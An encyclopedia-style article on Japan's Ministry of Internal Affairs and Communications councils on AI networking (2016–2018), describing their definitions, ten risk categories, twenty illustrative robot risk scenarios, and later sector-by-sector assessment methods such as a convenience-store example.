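# Catalogues of Risk Scenarios for Networked AI Systems in National Policy

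## What an AI network is and why governments write scenarios about it

A scenario catalogue is a set of short, concrete accounts of how a technology could cause harm. It groups the accounts by kind of risk and describes each one under the same headings, so that officials, companies and the public can compare them and prepare. Some governments have asked expert councils to write such accounts for AI systems that work over networks with other AI systems, robots, vehicles and people. The fullest early example comes from Japan, where a council at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) published twenty scenarios about robots in June 2016.

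*ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (2016), the final report of the Conference on Networking among AIs (ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議), includes an entry on robots whose modules can link up flexibly over a network. In this scenario, some modules link up in a way nobody planned, the system processes data in ways nobody foresaw, and the robot behaves unexpectedly.

This can happen without a faulty part or an attacker, because the trouble comes from the connections between the parts. The council studied networks, and was interested in an individual AI mainly as part of one.

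### The definition and the four stages

The council had defined its terms two months earlier in its interim report of 15 April, ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議's *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016). An AI network system is an information and communications network that includes AI systems as components. AI networking means building and upgrading such systems, and in the full text of its final report the council stated explicitly that upgrading includes linking AIs to each other.

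The "network" here is the communications network, so a single AI that people reach over the internet counts, even if no other AI is involved. The council also included AIs that run offline, because most of them could technically connect and it expected more and more of them to do so. This definition excludes very little, so the catalogue lists opaque algorithms, which are a problem for AI in general, alongside a robot whose modules link up in unplanned ways.

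A later council still saw a reason to emphasize the network. In a 2017 draft report from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, it argued that connecting AI systems to the internet and other networks increases their effects and lets those effects spread instantly over long distances.

AI networking also overlaps with the Internet of Things, the practice of connecting objects to the internet to collect and use data. That term covers coordination between machines, but the council also wanted to include virtual reality and direct links between brains and computers, which involve coordination between people and things or among people. It expected AI to move into robots and wearable devices until AI network systems made up most of what it called intelligent information technology.

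The council forecast that AI networking would pass through four stages:

1. AIs work alone. Each supports people, usually over the internet, without cooperating with other AIs. Searching case law for a law office is one of the council's examples, and screening for an insurer is another.
2. AIs link to each other, and parts of society begin to adjust themselves automatically. A self-driving car, for instance, works with sensors on utility poles and with nearby servers to tell the cars behind it about the road surface in real time.
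3. AI network systems extend human abilities. Sensors sharpen a person's senses and robotic machinery adds to the body's powers, while equipment that decodes brain activity and feeds it back connects consciousness directly to an information space.
4. People and AI network systems coexist. The systems surround people like air, and the council imagined them as a capable butler, or even as something like a friend or relative with whom a person shares troubles.

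The council later used these stages as a time axis on which to place each risk. It treated the boundaries between them as loose because AI networking advances continuously. It also had recent evidence that forecasts in this field go out of date quickly. In September 2014, autonomous behaviour that copes with a changing environment, such as self-driving, was expected by about 2020. By December 2015, according to the interim report, the technology was already just one step away.

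### The councils and the society they aimed at

The catalogue goes back to a 2015 recommendation by an MIC study group on the future of increasingly intelligent information technology. The group concluded that artificial intelligence with powers of cognition, judgement and creation that might match a human's was certain to arrive in the near future, and advised basing policy on that assumption. It named five urgent tasks: setting principles for research and development, addressing the ethical and legal problems of deployment, protecting privacy, designing a society that takes coexistence with such technology for granted, and assessing the technology's effects and risks. The scenarios grew out of the assessment task.

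MIC's Institute for Information and Communications Policy set up the council in February 2016 to continue this work. Osamu Sudo, a professor of information studies at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. Its members included computer scientists, AI engineers, philosophers, lawyers and economists, and subcommittees did part of the work, including one on law and risk. The council aimed to describe the society Japan should work towards, estimate how AI networking would affect the economy and society, examine the risks, and identify urgent problems. The interim report covers all four, and the final report of 20 June 2016 added the robot scenarios.

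A successor council, the Conference toward AI Network Society, began work in October 2016, and Sudo chaired it as well. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *The Conference toward AI Network Society* (2022) describes its task as examining the social, economic, ethical and legal issues of AI networking across society. The council later wrote guidelines for developers and users. Tsuchiya (2018), presenting the Japanese work at an international forum on the information society, called the council an advisory expert group whose duties included assessing impact and risks in each sector of society. In the final version of its 2017 report, which the ministry published after a public consultation, the council adopted its predecessor's forecast of AI networking and target society as the basis for its own deliberations.

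That target was the "Wisdom Network Society", in which people would live with AI network systems and use them to create, exchange and connect data, information and knowledge freely and safely. This would allow every field to develop creatively and vigorously. The council used "wisdom" to mean a human ability to deal with things, and it wanted people to be at the centre of this society and the systems to serve them.

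The council based its definition of risk on this vision. It defined a risk of AI networking as a negative effect on society that people ought to restrain before it occurs, judged in light of the target society and its eight basic principles. These principles include human dignity and individual autonomy, the controllability and transparency of AI network systems, and democratic participation in decisions about them.

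The council defines a risk as an effect that would pull society away from a chosen goal, whereas engineers and insurers usually define risk by the probability and size of a loss. The catalogue can therefore include scenarios that an insurer could not price, such as one about a robot that recreates a dead person from genetic and other material. In the official summary of the final report, the council marked the scale of damage in this scenario as uncertain and noted that it involves a value judgement. The drawback of this approach is that people who do not share the goal may not accept the list.

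The definition also affects what the scenarios leave out. The council explicitly included negative effects in its study of the general impact of AI networking, giving rising unemployment and falling average income as examples. It classed these under "impact", and none of its ten risk categories is about work. Someone who reads only the scenarios would not learn that the council worried about jobs, although it discussed them at length elsewhere in both reports.

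### Risk analysis and the case for scenarios

The council borrowed an existing procedure for handling risks. Japan's food safety administration divides risk analysis into assessment, management and communication, and ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management in organisations, has a similar structure. Assessment means locating a risk and estimating when the damage would occur, how likely it is and how large it would be. Management means deciding on a response and carrying it out. Communication means exchanging information and opinions with everyone who has a stake, throughout both assessment and management.

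The robot with the unplanned connections is one example of this. For assessment, the council proposed evaluating what influence each part of the networking has. For management, it proposed tracing the cause and, where necessary, repeating the integration tests that check whether the parts work together. For communication, it called for sharing information about the incident and explaining the countermeasures.

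The council treated risk management as a policy judgement, not a technical step that follows automatically from assessment. Whoever manages a risk has to weigh it against the benefits of the technology, and engineers are only one party to that decision. Communication therefore has to do more than reassure people, and the purposes the council listed include education and training, building trust in the responsible bodies, letting affected people take part in decisions, and settling disputes.

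The borrowed procedure runs into difficulty at the assessment stage. A food safety agency can often draw on records of past cases. The council separated predictable risks, whose probability and scale people can estimate, from uncertain risks, for which an estimate is difficult or impossible. It gave accidents with self-driving cars and drones as an example of predictable risks, and humanity losing control of AI network systems as an example of an uncertain one.

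The distinction has a background in law. German administrative lawyers traditionally call something a "danger" when harm is sufficiently probable, and the state may then use its classic police powers. They use "risk" in a narrower sense when the probability is lower or nobody can establish it reliably, and "residual risk" when it has to be accepted because of the limits of human knowledge and technology. More recently, as the council noted, uncertainty itself has become the main difference between risk and danger, and a branch of administration has developed to deal with it. If the state waited for proof of danger, it could not act on an uncertain risk until the harm was close.

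The council argued for scenarios because people usually predict risks from experience, and advanced technology creates new risks faster than experience of them can accumulate. For many of these risks, there is no record from which to calculate a probability or a likely scale of damage. The authorities still have to prepare, so the council concluded that they should imagine several ways things could go wrong and build arrangements that can respond quickly and flexibly to any of them. They need several scenarios because nobody knows which, if any, will happen. The council added that all such judgements rest on insufficient data and have to change as data arrive.

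Missing statistics do not fully explain why a council would turn to imagined cases, since it could also ask experts for estimates, as this council did for the benefits of AI networking. The Mitsubishi Research Institute interviewed at least five experts per sector and calculated from their answers that AI networking would add 68 trillion yen to Japan's GDP in 2045, though individual answers implied anything from 23 to 111 trillion. The risk chapter of the interim report contains no comparable figure. In the final report, the council rated most of its scenarios for likelihood, from low to high, with "uncertain" available for the rest. The scenarios give people something definite enough to rate and plan for, but they do not really replace probabilities, because the ratings are still expert opinion.

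Writing scenarios can also help correct a forecast, which is perhaps the best evidence in their favour. The council at first expected loss of control only in the fourth stage. It then worked through cases such as an intruder taking over a robot's internal software, and found that small, local losses of control could occur much earlier.

The council acknowledged that expert opinion has its own problems. As science takes on less certain questions, experts increasingly disagree about how serious a risk is, and someone has to decide which scientific knowledge to rely on. The council expected this problem to arise for AI networking and offered no rule for solving it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, had predicted that self-improving AI would bring a "singularity", a point of unknown technological evolution, by 2045. Most of the 2015 study group thought that AI would by then surpass people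 in some respects but would not match them in abilities that depend on having a body and a social life. The group agreed that AI could surpass humans over a longer period. Scenarios about the fourth stage seem urgent or fanciful depending on which of these views their authors hold.

Drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the council warned that non-experts err in a different way, tending to overrate risks that stand out or are easy to picture compared with those that are harder to imagine. It wanted many kinds of stakeholders to take part in assessment, and it wanted the assessment to rest on reliable grounds.

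This warning also applies to scenario-writing, and to the choice of robots in particular, because a vivid account makes a risk easier to picture. The council explained in the final report that it had started with robots because they are physical objects, so their uses and risks are comparatively easy to imagine. That is a sensible way to test a method, but it means that the twenty scenarios come from the part of the field that is easiest to imagine, which may not be where the worst risks lie. Software that doesn't control a robot could do as much damage and be much harder to picture.

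Governments also have to decide how far to act on a risk that nobody can measure. The precautionary principle calls for preventive measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens, even if the science is not certain. It has won international support, mostly in environmental policy, but has no settled definition. Critics such as Sunstein object that preventing one risk can create another, so nobody can follow the principle consistently. The council took neither side and asked that any preventive policy for AI networking consider both the principle and the criticism. Its own catalogue includes an example of the difficulty. If somebody hijacks a robot, the proposed response is to cut it off from the network and stop it, but the same entry lists the further risk that nothing can do the robot's job until it is running again.

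The council also doubted that regulation alone could deal with uncertain risks, since officials struggle to predict what form such risks will take. It favoured a mix of instruments, including economic incentives, public information, disclosure duties, impact assessments and self-regulation. Scenarios suit this mix because people outside government can use them too. The council hoped that developers and providers of AI services would read them and take precautions voluntarily, while ministries used them to plan policy.

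It called the twenty robot scenarios a trial and a model for later ones, and said they did not cover everything that could go wrong. The successor council kept the method. In the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ＡＩネットワーク化が社会・経済にもたらす影響とリスクの評価について* (2016), a planning paper of 15 December, the council's secretariat proposed continuing the scenario analysis with concrete use cases and, as far as possible, assessing each case's benefits and risks together.

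## Choosing the risk categories and giving each its scenarios

Japan's ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 chose its risk categories before it set out scenarios for them. The secretariat's discussion paper on risk for the first meeting, in February 2016, already separated functional risks from legal and rights risks in its table of contents. The interim report of April kept this division and set out ten categories. The scenarios followed in June, two for each category.

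The council therefore wrote its scenarios to fit a scheme it already had. It gave every category two scenarios, so a reader can't tell from the table whether crime or opacity is the larger problem.

In its final report, the council credited four members in particular with helping to write the scenarios. According to the council's membership list, they were Ryota Akasaka, a researcher at Keio University's graduate school of media design; Yoichiro Itakura, a lawyer; Tatsuya Kurosaka, a consulting fellow at the ministry's research institute; and Takafumi Nakanishi of the International University of Japan. None was listed as affiliated with a company that makes or operates robots. The council hoped that people from every field concerned would help extend the scenarios later.

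### The two families

In its interim report, the council defined a functional risk as the risk that an AI network system does not properly perform the functions people expect of it. The four categories of functional risk are security, the communications network, opacity, and loss of control. A legal and rights risk is the risk that such a system harms rights or other legally protected interests. Its six categories are accidents, crime, the interests of consumers and similar groups, privacy and personal information, human dignity and individual autonomy, and democracy and the machinery of government.

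The council justified the split in one sentence, saying it was useful for discussing how to assess and manage the risks. It added that many risks need both technical and legal treatment, which suggests its reasoning. Engineers can look for a fault and repair it when a system doesn't work, but when a system harms somebody, people also have to settle whose interests deserve protection and who is responsible, which are legal questions. A list of technical faults would also miss cases in which a robot does what its designers intended and still harms somebody.

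In six of the ten categories, the council placed one scenario at the stage where AIs work alone and the other at the stage where they link up. These pairs give some idea of what networking adds to a risk.

### Functional risks

The security category covers hacking and other cyberattacks on AI network systems. In its overview of the interim report, the council also mentioned secret attacks whose victims never notice the damage. In the simpler of the two scenarios, attackers break into a robot and use it as a stepping stone, and they may extract information or operate the robot themselves. In the networked version, they attack the cloud service or another AI network system that the robot relies on. Information could again leak and robots could be misused, but the council expected more harm, presumably because many robots can depend on one service.

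The council grouped three problems under the communications network. A fault in the network can make an AI malfunction, a cloud service can lose or leak data or break down, and many different AIs sharing a network can produce events that nobody intended. Nakanishi had submitted a paper to the council on this last problem. In one scenario, the network slows or stops, and a robot that depends on it freezes or does something unexpected. In the other, the modules of the robot described earlier link up in a way nobody planned. An engineer inspecting the parts one at a time could find the fault in the first scenario but might miss the one in the second.

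Opacity means that people cannot see how an AI reaches its results, which makes the system difficult or impossible to control properly. The council began with a simple case, a robot whose badly designed interface makes it hard for the user to check how or why the robot acted as it did. A better interface might solve that. In the companion scenario, several networked AIs jointly operate one robot through complicated layers, which increases uncertainty and hides the grounds for the robot's actions. This is harder to fix because the explanation may not lie in any one AI. Each AI's records could show what it contributed without showing why the combination produced a particular movement.

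When the council wrote about loss of control in April, it described an AI network system running wild and listed the arrival of superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond the human level. The June scenarios are much smaller. In one, a robot stops obeying its owner after somebody hijacks its firmware, or built-in software, or installs an unauthorised update. In the other, a self-driving car malfunctions on the road. The car has level 3 automation, so it drives itself under certain conditions but the driver must be ready to take over. The driver can't, either because the machine prevents it or because the driver has lost the necessary skill after years of being driven.

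Neither scenario requires a machine that is smarter than its owner. This makes the category more useful to a transport ministry or a robot maker, which can address firmware and driving skills. It also leaves the table without a scenario for the kind of loss of control that put the category on the list.

### Legal and rights risks

The accident category covers accidents caused by cars, robots and other machines acting autonomously. The council again used a level 3 car for the first scenario, in which the driver has both hands off the wheel and cannot react properly in an emergency. In the second, self-driving cars share false information over the network, or begin to "resonate", which seems to mean that they amplify each other's reactions. The traffic system breaks down and accidents follow. False information passed between cars can affect a whole road network, not just the people near one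 careless driver.

One of the council's two crime scenarios uses a fraud well known in Japan, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble and persuades the victim, often an old person, to hand over money. The accomplice who collects the cash from the victim or withdraws it from a machine runs the greatest risk of arrest. In the scenario, a friendly-looking humanoid robot does this job. The other scenario is set much later in the forecast. Person A's brain is connected to an AI and a robot, and Person B takes control of the connection and commits a crime through A. The council noted that someone would have to decide how to assign responsibility, since A may not have chosen the act.

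The consumer category covers harm to consumers, young people and the elderly when AI network systems are badly used, and both scenarios feature a robot dog. In the first, the owner knows too little about technology to keep the dog's software up to date. The dog catches a virus that lets strangers control it remotely, and the owner suffers a burglary or a leak of personal information. In the second, the dog sings using a company's network service. When the company goes bankrupt, the dog stops singing, and its elderly owner is so shocked that their health declines.

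The singing dog is one of the more carefully observed entries, though it may sound trivial next to terrorism or runaway machines. The owner has come to depend on a service that a distant company can no longer afford to run, and may not have understood that buying the dog did not guarantee it would keep singing. The scenario involves no attack on the dog and no fault in it.

The council had two worries about privacy. People may lose control of their personal information because they cannot see how AI network systems collect and use it. The systems may also infer things that a person never disclosed, including beliefs, health and future behaviour. In one scenario, a service robot builds a profile of its user, and information about the user's health spreads to others. The information may be wrong, or it may lead to discrimination. In the other, a service robot working with a delivery drone picks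 up what the user talks about, and the drone automatically delivers related goods. The user receives unwanted goods and has no proper way to correct the system.

Under dignity and autonomy, the council worried that AI network systems could steer people's decisions without their noticing. It also thought that AIs with more than human intelligence might unsettle a human-centred system of values. In the scenario closest to the first concern, somebody manipulates the information a user receives through a robot, and thereby the user's judgement. In the other, a robot recreates a dead person. The council described this robot as very close to a human clone in everything except the flesh.

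The table departs furthest from the definitions in the category of democracy and government. In April the council wrote about AI network systems that manipulate citizens' voting and other behaviour. It also feared that governments might use AI in ways that hide how they reach decisions and blur who is responsible for them. The June scenarios describe different risks. In one, foreigners use telexistence robots, which let an operator see and act in a distant place as if there, to "land" in Japan without passing through immigration. Border control stops working properly and terrorists get in. In the other, robots that people have thrown away form a gang and demand the vote and other rights. The council wanted to examine first whether such "stray robots" could ever be intelligent enough to make this demand, and whether they would.

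### Cases that belong in both families

The council conceded that its two families overlap. It said quite a few risks have both functional and legal sides, and gave accidents as the example. It presumably placed accidents in the legal family because they injure people and the law protects life and health, but a crash caused by defective software is just as clearly a functional failure.

For two scenarios in the table, the choice of family made no difference to the response. Under loss of control, the driver of a level 3 car cannot take over when the car malfunctions. Under accidents, the driver of a level 3 car has let go of the wheel and cannot respond in an emergency. These are nearly the same event, and the council used the same words for both in the assessment, management and communication fields. Both entries recommend tests and courses to keep up drivers' skills, for instance.

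The families also do not reliably separate technical remedies from legal ones. Most responses to functional risks are technical, such as keeping logs or finding and closing security holes, but compulsory tests for drivers would need a legal basis. In the legal family, the council's remedies for the infected robot dog are technical ones, namely automatic updates and a way to stop or disconnect it. The hijacked brain connection requires better security and logging as well as thought about responsibility.

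The categories overlap because the functional ones mostly describe what goes wrong, while the legal ones mostly describe who or what is harmed. An intrusion can cause a loss of privacy, for example, so one event can easily involve both. The council recognised this when it listed further risks that each scenario could set off, but it filed every scenario under a single heading. Two labels for each scenario, one for the failure and one for the interest harmed, would have suited its material better.

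The split is most useful for harms that occur without any malfunction. The friendly robot that collects money for fraudsters and the robot that carries a foreign operator's presence across a border may both be working properly. The singing dog stops because of a bankruptcy, and the copy of a dead person is troubling because it is a good copy. Engineers cannot solve such problems by making the machine work as intended. Somebody has to decide what people may do with it, or what a company owes its customers when a service ends.

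Another reason accidents need legal attention is that a robot that runs on a network service falls under two sets of rules. According to the interim report, internet rules rely largely on users taking responsibility for themselves, whereas rules for physical goods rely on the manufacturer's liability for defects. If the robot injures someone, the owner, the manufacturer and the service provider could each blame the other two. The council called for work on reconciling the rules, but the risk categories alone do not determine who should pay.

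Hideaki Shiroyama, a University of Tokyo professor who chaired the successor council's impact assessment subcommittee, presented its working method in March 2017. He treated security, opacity and loss of control as common to every use of AI once the systems are linked, and the subcommittee left them out of the individual entries. This was sensible, because an intruder can disable a linked system in a hospital or on a farm, and repeating the point for every setting would add little. But it also shows that three of the four functional categories are poorly suited to distinguishing one use of AI from another.

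### Why robots, and what they left out

The council started with robots, emphasising that physical objects are easier to imagine in use. It also had a practical reason, because it expected the use of robots as parts of AI network systems to grow quickly in many areas of society.

The council also interpreted "robot" broadly and flexibly, because it feared that the traditional engineering definition would miss much of what robots did. Engineers had defined a robot as a machine with sensors, an intelligent control system and a drive mechanism. On a network, these parts no longer have to be in one machine, because a separate control system can reach and move all kinds of objects. The table about robots therefore includes self-driving cars, delivery drones and an AI connected to a brain.

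Even so, the table leaves out malware that uses AI, systems that influence elections, and official decisions that citizens cannot examine. All three were in the April overview, and all can happen without a machine that moves. The council had also used an AI that screens applicants for an insurer to illustrate the earliest stage of its forecast. Such a system could treat thousands of people unfairly, and none of the twenty scenarios would cover it.

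Robots do not explain every gap, however. The April overview lists terrorists' use of autonomous weapons, which are physical machines and fit the council's definition well, but neither crime scenario includes them. No scenario is set in a factory, in a hospital or on a farm, although robots could plainly cause harm there. Each category had room for only two scenarios, so the council had to leave some risks out, but it did not explain how it chose.

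The table also covers networks of AIs less than its title suggests. Five of the twenty scenarios depend on several AIs or machines acting together: the unplanned modules, the robot with several controllers, the cars with false information, the robot and drone that deliver unwanted goods, and the gang of stray robots. In most of the others, something goes wrong with one machine, and the network mainly gives an attacker a way in or carries a service. This follows from the council's broad definition of an AI network system.

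Robots also affected how the public heard about the work. Whalen (2016), in *Rogue Robots*, covered the report for an anime news site four days after its release, and began by asking whether robots could demand the vote, become criminals or revolt. The article mentions hacking mainly to say that the risks go beyond it. One short piece in a specialist outlet cannot show how the Japanese press as a whole covered the report. But it gave a scenario that the council had rated as unlikely, and placed in the last stage of its forecast, more prominence than the break-ins that the council considered highly likely to happen soon. Stray robots were the kind of easily pictured risk that the council had warned about in April.

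In a note to the April list, the council explained that the risks were only illustrative and that others might arise. It said much the same about the scenarios in the final report, and wanted later groups to add more and keep revising the old ones, including their ratings. The lack of an election scenario is therefore no evidence that the council considered election interference unlikely. But the note does not help an official who has only these twenty scenarios to plan with, and the council offered no test for when the list was complete enough.

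### Effects that are both benefit and harm

In the 2017 presentation on technology assessment, the impartial study of how a technology affects society, benefits included, Shiroyama questioned whether people compiling a catalogue of risks can tell harm from benefit. Shiroyama pointed out that some effects are both positive and negative, such as job cuts, which make a company more efficient but deprive the people who lose their jobs of income. The 2016 council had earlier interviewed Shiroyama about uncertain risks and drew on the conversation when it argued for scenarios.

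The 2016 council had noticed such effects but did not build them into its categories or write scenarios about them. In a chapter of the final report about human life in the future society, it welcomed the idea that machines would take over much production and free people from labour, but acknowledged fears that employment would shrink. It hoped that remote work and automatic translation would let people work from anywhere, but saw that people might also be required to work wherever they were, at any time. It noted that robotic limbs could help disabled people, and that using the same technology to enhance healthy bodies raises questions of medical ethics.

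Job cuts fit neither family well. The system works, so there is no functional failure, and the employer may be entitled to reduce staff, so there may be no violation of a legal right. Whether the effect is a harm depends on who bears it and what happens to the savings, and a single entry for "damage" cannot record these details.

The successor council tried to deal with this by assessing benefits and risks side by side. In its draft entry on manufacturing, which Shiroyama presented, the impacts column covers automated production and the automatic detection of defective goods. It lists higher efficiency, better quality and a reduced need for workers. The risks column lists the hacking of production robots. This entry improves on the robot table because officials reading it would at least see the lost jobs. However, it still counts those losses as an impact, and the fields for managing the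 risk do not include retraining or income support.

Shiroyama also sketched another way to divide the field, with four headings:

- safety, both of people's bodies and of transactions
- security, for example against terrorism
- inequality, including its effects through employment
- values, such as autonomy

Job losses clearly belong under inequality in this scheme. A robot injury and a faulty automated contract would both come under safety, whereas the 2016 council would probably have separated accidents from consumer interests. The scheme is less helpful with opacity, because a decision that nobody can trace might cause harm under any of the four headings. Opacity would then become a condition that makes other harms more likely instead of a category of its own. Shiroyama offered these headings as a possibility and did not work out scenarios for them.

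The presentation treats the choice of headings as part of a larger problem of framing, which is deciding what belongs to the technical system and which effects count. Shiroyama referred to European and British assessments that had concentrated on work, and asked how far an assessment should cover military uses or education in ethics. An assessor also has to choose which future to assume. A study that takes today's industries as given will find different risks from one that imagines several possible societies, and people may disagree about which society to aim for. Such disagreement poses a difficulty for the 2016 definition of risk, which depends on a single target society.

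Another scheme starts from features of the network itself. In an annex to a draft report, the successor council identified three: different companies' AIs connect in complicated ways, some AIs coordinate many others and gather information and authority, and information spreads among them all. The council then listed problems that could follow. AI systems may fail to coordinate or may behave unexpectedly, and one company's trouble may spread through the whole system. People may be unable to verify the decisions of the network as a whole, and combining information from different fields may violate privacy.

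Several of these problems were already in the ten categories. The annex adds the danger that a few AIs become too powerful, so that their decisions put companies or individuals at a disadvantage. The 2016 council had planned to monitor the concentration of data in the market, but as a matter of competition policy, and none of its risk categories covered it. An AI that coordinates many others could be secure and lawful and still leave everyone else little choice but to accept its decisions.

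## Searching for scenarios sector by sector

The 2016 council matched its twenty robot scenarios to risk categories, and none was set in a factory, in a hospital or on a farm. Its successor divided society into sectors first and looked for risks in each, which can prevent such gaps. At its first meeting, on 10 November 2016, the successor council's impact assessment subcommittee received a proposed procedure, *AIネットワーク化による影響及びリスクの分析・評価の進め方について* (2016), from the consultancy 野村総合研究所 (Nomura Research Institute). The firm wanted the assessment to be realistic rather than unconstrained.

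The council already had its four-stage forecast and its target society, but Nomura thought it was hard to describe the effects and risks distinctive to each stage from these alone. An assessor who reads that "AIs link to each other" still has to work out what changes for someone buying lunch.

### Three possible starting points

Nomura compared three ways of making the stages more concrete. One is to start with the state of the network at each stage, which the council had already defined. This works for issues that depend on the system itself. Other issues, such as whether patients trust a robot nurse, do not follow from how the robot is connected. These have to be added separately, and Nomura expected their placement in the stages to vary.

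Starting from example services makes it easier to think concretely, but a council can only list so many, so coverage is limited. The examples also influence the discussion, making it hard to discuss matters that cut across services. The robot table of June 2016 arguably had both weaknesses.

Nomura recommended a third approach, assuming changes in supply and demand. The assessors would first write down what the technology can do at each stage and what citizens and companies will accept, and then look for effects. They could then describe the effects stage by stage and from several viewpoints. Nomura acknowledged that the changes are only assumptions and that nobody can supply evidence for them. A set of scenarios built this way can be consistent and still rest on wrong assumptions.

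### The axes of change

Nomura chose AI recognition, AI analysis and robots on the supply side, and acceptance by citizens and by companies on the demand side. The expert systems in the first row are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists.

| Stage | AI recognition and analysis | Robots | Citizens accept | Companies accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Images and sound; expert systems, with people handling exceptions | Routine work on standard objects in closed spaces | AI behind the scenes, in unemotional matters; people decide | Routine tasks with values set in advance; low risk |
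| 2 | Combined judgements from video and other data; autonomous planning, including exceptions | The same work in open spaces | AI in emotional matters too | Non-routine tasks |
| 3 | The meaning of language; much better recognition of surroundings | Irregular work, including non-standard objects, in closed spaces | AI that deals with them directly; people still decide | Judgements that weigh several values |
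| 4 | Concepts and knowledge | Irregular work in open spaces | AI that makes some of the decisions | Medium-risk fields |

Nomura treated these developments as independent, so robots might reach the last row while citizens were still in the first. But the next step of the procedure considers one stage at a time, and the assessor reads each row as if everything in it arrived together. The table therefore has no place for a shop whose robots can do every job but whose customers refuse to speak to them, although such a mismatch could easily cause trouble.

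### A convenience store at four stages

For each sector and stage, the assessors would then write a short scenario and add its effects, its risks and, if possible, a quantitative indicator. Nomura left the effects and risks blank in its template. It did write the scenarios for one example, a convenience store, and noted that the sector scenarios needed more work:

1. The store sells goods without cashiers, using self-service checkouts, surveillance cameras and robots. Staff still decide what to stock and how to display it.
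2. Automated transport, store operations and sales records link up. The system can respond by itself to changes in demand that are hard to predict, such as those caused by a local event. People mainly supervise and approve.
3. Machines take over communication with customers. They can identify a brand of cigarettes or arrange a parcel delivery, and the human staff mostly operate equipment remotely and deal with emergencies.
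4. A "concierge robot" becomes the starting point for buying every kind of consumer product, not just food and daily necessities. Customers enjoy talking to it and trust its judgement and suggestions.

The assessors also draw the sector's value chain, the series of steps that brings a product to its buyer, and identify the people involved at each step. For retail, Nomura listed sales planning, purchasing and store operations, carried out by shop staff, head-office staff and managers. The assessors also follow the flow of services and information to manufacturers and carriers, because networking spreads information to related industries. They do not examine how those industries work internally. This keeps the task manageable, but the assessment would show a fault that begins deep inside a carrier's systems only when it reached the shop.

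### The ten checkpoints

Nomura drew up ten checkpoints for benefits and ten for harms, which the assessors would apply across all sectors. The benefits include convenience for users, higher productivity, faster decisions and better use of resources. Another is a stronger bargaining position, which is good for the company that gains it but not for the supplier it bargains with, so the list seems to take a company's point of view here.

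The ten checkpoints for harms are:

1. cybersecurity
2. privacy
3. safe and transparent development and operation
4. protection of users from harm and nuisance
5. new social norms and ethics
6. intellectual property
7. information literacy
8. inequality
9. the environment and people's physical and mental health
10. rules and customs for cooperation between people and AI

Nomura connected each harm to a feature of AI network systems or to the way people use them. For example, because the systems work on any device and over any connection, attackers can more easily gather the information they need and hide the evidence. Attacks may then become more frequent, and more AI products may be hijacked for further attacks. An assessor can check this chain from feature to effect to risk, which a bare heading such as "cybersecurity" would not allow.

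The checkpoints cover some subjects that the 2016 council's ten risk categories lacked, including inequality, intellectual property disputes, energy use and electronic waste. They also cover job losses, though Nomura filed these under norms and ethics, where a labour ministry might miss them. Crime and democracy have no checkpoint of their own.

Nomura derived no risks for the convenience store. The following four risks, which neither Nomura nor the council proposed, illustrate how an assessor might use the checkpoints.

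- **Stage 1, privacy.** The cameras that replace the cashier film every shopper. The company combines the footage with payment records and identifies people who never agreed to this.
- **Stage 2, safe and transparent operation.** A faulty sales record shows a rush for bottled water. The store's system orders more, the carrier's system reroutes its vans and the bottler's system changes its production plan. The employee who approved the order cannot tell which system made the mistake.
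- **Stage 3, information literacy.** An elderly customer cannot make the robot understand which delivery service she wants. The remote operator is busy with an emergency at another branch, so she leaves with her parcel.
- **Stage 4, norms and ethics.** Customers let the concierge robot choose nearly everything and stop comparing products. The retailer adjusts it to favour goods with higher profit margins, and few people notice.

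Only the bottled-water case depends on AIs being linked to each other. The privacy problem could continue through all the later stages, so the assessors would have to keep assessing old risks as well as looking for new ones.

### Why Nomura wanted parallel assessment

野村総合研究所 proposed assessing sector-specific and cross-sector matters at the same time. It considered it difficult for a council to finish its sector assessments first and then collect what they have in common. When the two are assessed together, the assessors sort each effect as they find it, either as specific to the sector or as common to several.

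Nomura gave little explanation, but we can guess the reasons. Sixteen teams working separately would probably describe the same privacy problem differently, and someone would have to reconcile their descriptions afterwards. A risk that looks minor in every sector might also be serious in total, but no single team would have reason to report it. Teams working in parallel need shared checkpoints from the start so that they have a common basis for deciding which risks belong together.

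Answering the common questions once would also save the assessors a lot of work. Nomura's diagram has sixteen sectors, the same number the 2016 council used. With four stages and ten checkpoints for harms, the assessors would face 640 questions before considering any benefits.

### The assessments of 2017 and 2018

At its second meeting, in January 2017, the subcommittee also heard Hironobu Azuma of the Japan Research Institute present a paper on assessment methods, 東 (2017), in *複雑化する社会におけるAIネットワーク化のエコシステム*. The assessments the council eventually published only partly resemble Nomura's procedure. They start from services, identify the people involved and consider benefits and risks together, but they compare two phases instead of four stages and do not use the ten checkpoints as headings.

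The council made a quick preliminary assessment to support its draft guidelines for AI developers. It covered ten use cases: disaster response, vehicles, health, education, retail and logistics, manufacturing and maintenance, farming, lending, public infrastructure, and daily life. According to Shiroyama's March 2017 presentation, the members drew on existing collections, including one from Stanford University's AI100 project, and on cases they supplied themselves. They compared AI systems that work alone with those that cooperate.

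In the disaster case, a drone working alone searches for survivors, and the main worry is that it loses its connection or that hackers disable it. Once the systems cooperate, they can distribute rescuers, vehicles and supplies in real time. The council saw a risk that people who do not use AI would drop down the queue for rescue or out of it. It also feared that one system might demand too much for its own users and worsen the result for everybody. An engineer who tested the drone by itself would find neither problem.

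For its longer-running sector assessment, the council replaced the sixteen earlier sectors, ten of which were industries defined by what they supplied, with twelve fields organised around users. Seven of these fields concern individuals, three the public sector and two industry. The council expected AI networks to combine services from different industries, so sorting use cases by industry would have split many of them between sectors.

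ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議's *報告書2017* (2017), the council's report for 2017, covers town planning, health and goods. A year later, ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議's *報告書2018* (2018) added public administration, mobility and housing. The draft annexes to the two reports contain 29 use cases, 14 in the first and 15 in the second. One from each field gives an idea of their range:

| Field | Service | A risk the council listed |
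|---|---|---|
| Town planning | Smart meters show which homes are empty, and automated patrol cars respond | Patrols neglect the area around empty homes, or several cars rush to the same place |
| Health | A system plans meals from health data and orders the ingredients, and a robot cooks them | The meals damage the person's health |
| Goods | Lenders track goods that serve as security for a loan | A company trains its AI to supply false information in its favour |
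| Administration | The state uses profiling to suggest jobs and marriage partners | Profiles, education records and incomes leak |
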